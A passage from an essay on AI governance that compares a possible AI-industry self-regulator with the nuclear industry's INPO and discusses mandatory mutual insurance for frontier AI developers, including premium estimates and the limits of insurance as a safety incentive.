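That case also shows how much INPO relies on the government. The NRC can take away a plant's license, so a company that ignores INPO risks trouble with a much more powerful regulator. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), names three conditions that made the system work: peer pressure, a shared and fragile public reputation, and a constant threat of further regulation.

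AI companies meet the first condition well enough, since their handful of chief executives could meet as often as nuclear chief executives do. Bhardwaj argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that they also meet the second and are "hostages of one another". This is only partly convincing, because AI companies can win customers from one another more easily than power companies could in 1979. Most American households then had to buy electricity from their local utility, whereas a company that uses OpenAI's models can switch to Anthropic's within weeks.

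The third condition is the hardest to meet. The June executive order rules out mandatory licensing, so no US regulator can close a developer as the NRC can close a reactor. A reactor also stays in one place and changes slowly, which makes it much easier to inspect than a model.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that researchers who draw on nuclear power for domestic AI rules are quite optimistic. Nuclear power is a better model than the humanitarian clusters for designing a self-regulator, because the nuclear industry's self-regulator, INPO, solved the monitoring problem that the clusters avoided. But the clusters are a better guide to what happens when a self-regulator has no government behind it, and three AI companies are now planning one of that kind. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

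The oil industry faced the same choice after the 2010 BP spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The White House commission on the spill considered recommending an oil industry version of INPO, which its co-chairman told Claims Journal would supplement strong federal regulation.

### Could insurers enforce the standards?

Nuclear companies own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sells policies only to members of INPO. A company that left INPO would therefore lose that coverage. The Standards Authority has no such penalty for leaving.

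Insurance alone did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident. An ordinary insurer already covered the plants for harm to the public, and from 1975 a federal law required every operator to help pay for a major accident at any plant. But the operators would pay only after an accident, and they created a mutual insurer and a serious inspection system only after Three Mile Island. Trout concludes that a mutual works better than an investor-owned insurer because its customers own it and so have a direct interest in one another's safety.

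Trout proposes that governments require the few most advanced developers to insure themselves against specific catastrophes, for at least about $2 billion each. The policies couldn't exclude attacks on infrastructure or assistance with weapons, and a company couldn't use an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent. If the developers failed to form a mutual insurer, the government would make insurers provide the cover jointly, at a higher price. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also proposes a mutual, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. The two recommendations are not independent, since Trout thanks Dattani for his comments. Trout also works for a company that insures AI, although it didn't fund his research.

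Insurers told Trout they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. A $300 million policy would therefore cost $18 million to $30 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $1.5 million for typical cyber insurance of the same size. Above about $500 million, he expects insurers wouldn't offer cover unless the government intervened.

Insurers, however, are already retreating from AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026). Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

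Even $2 billion may be too little to change a developer's behavior. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost $50 billion. Preventing it is worth $50 million a year to society but only $2 million a year to an insurer whose losses are capped at $2 billion. The accident would also damage the industry's reputation, which might well matter more to a mutual's members than the claim.

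Nobody has the accident records to price such a policy accurately either. Trout replies that an insurer can refuse to cover a company that lacks basic precautions, even if it can't calculate the exact risk. This is a good answer for known dangers, such as a test with a route to the internet. But he concedes that insurers have done badly with dangers they hadn't thought of, including the September 11, 2001 attacks.

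Insurance could also worsen an existing failure by giving AI companies another reason to hide break-ins from their rivals and the public. Trout acknowledges that insurers sometimes reduce their losses by helping customers avoid liability, for instance by hiring lawyers who bury damaging information. To prevent this, he recommends making developers liable for the harm they cause whether or not they were careless, which would leave lawyers fewer grounds to dispute liability.
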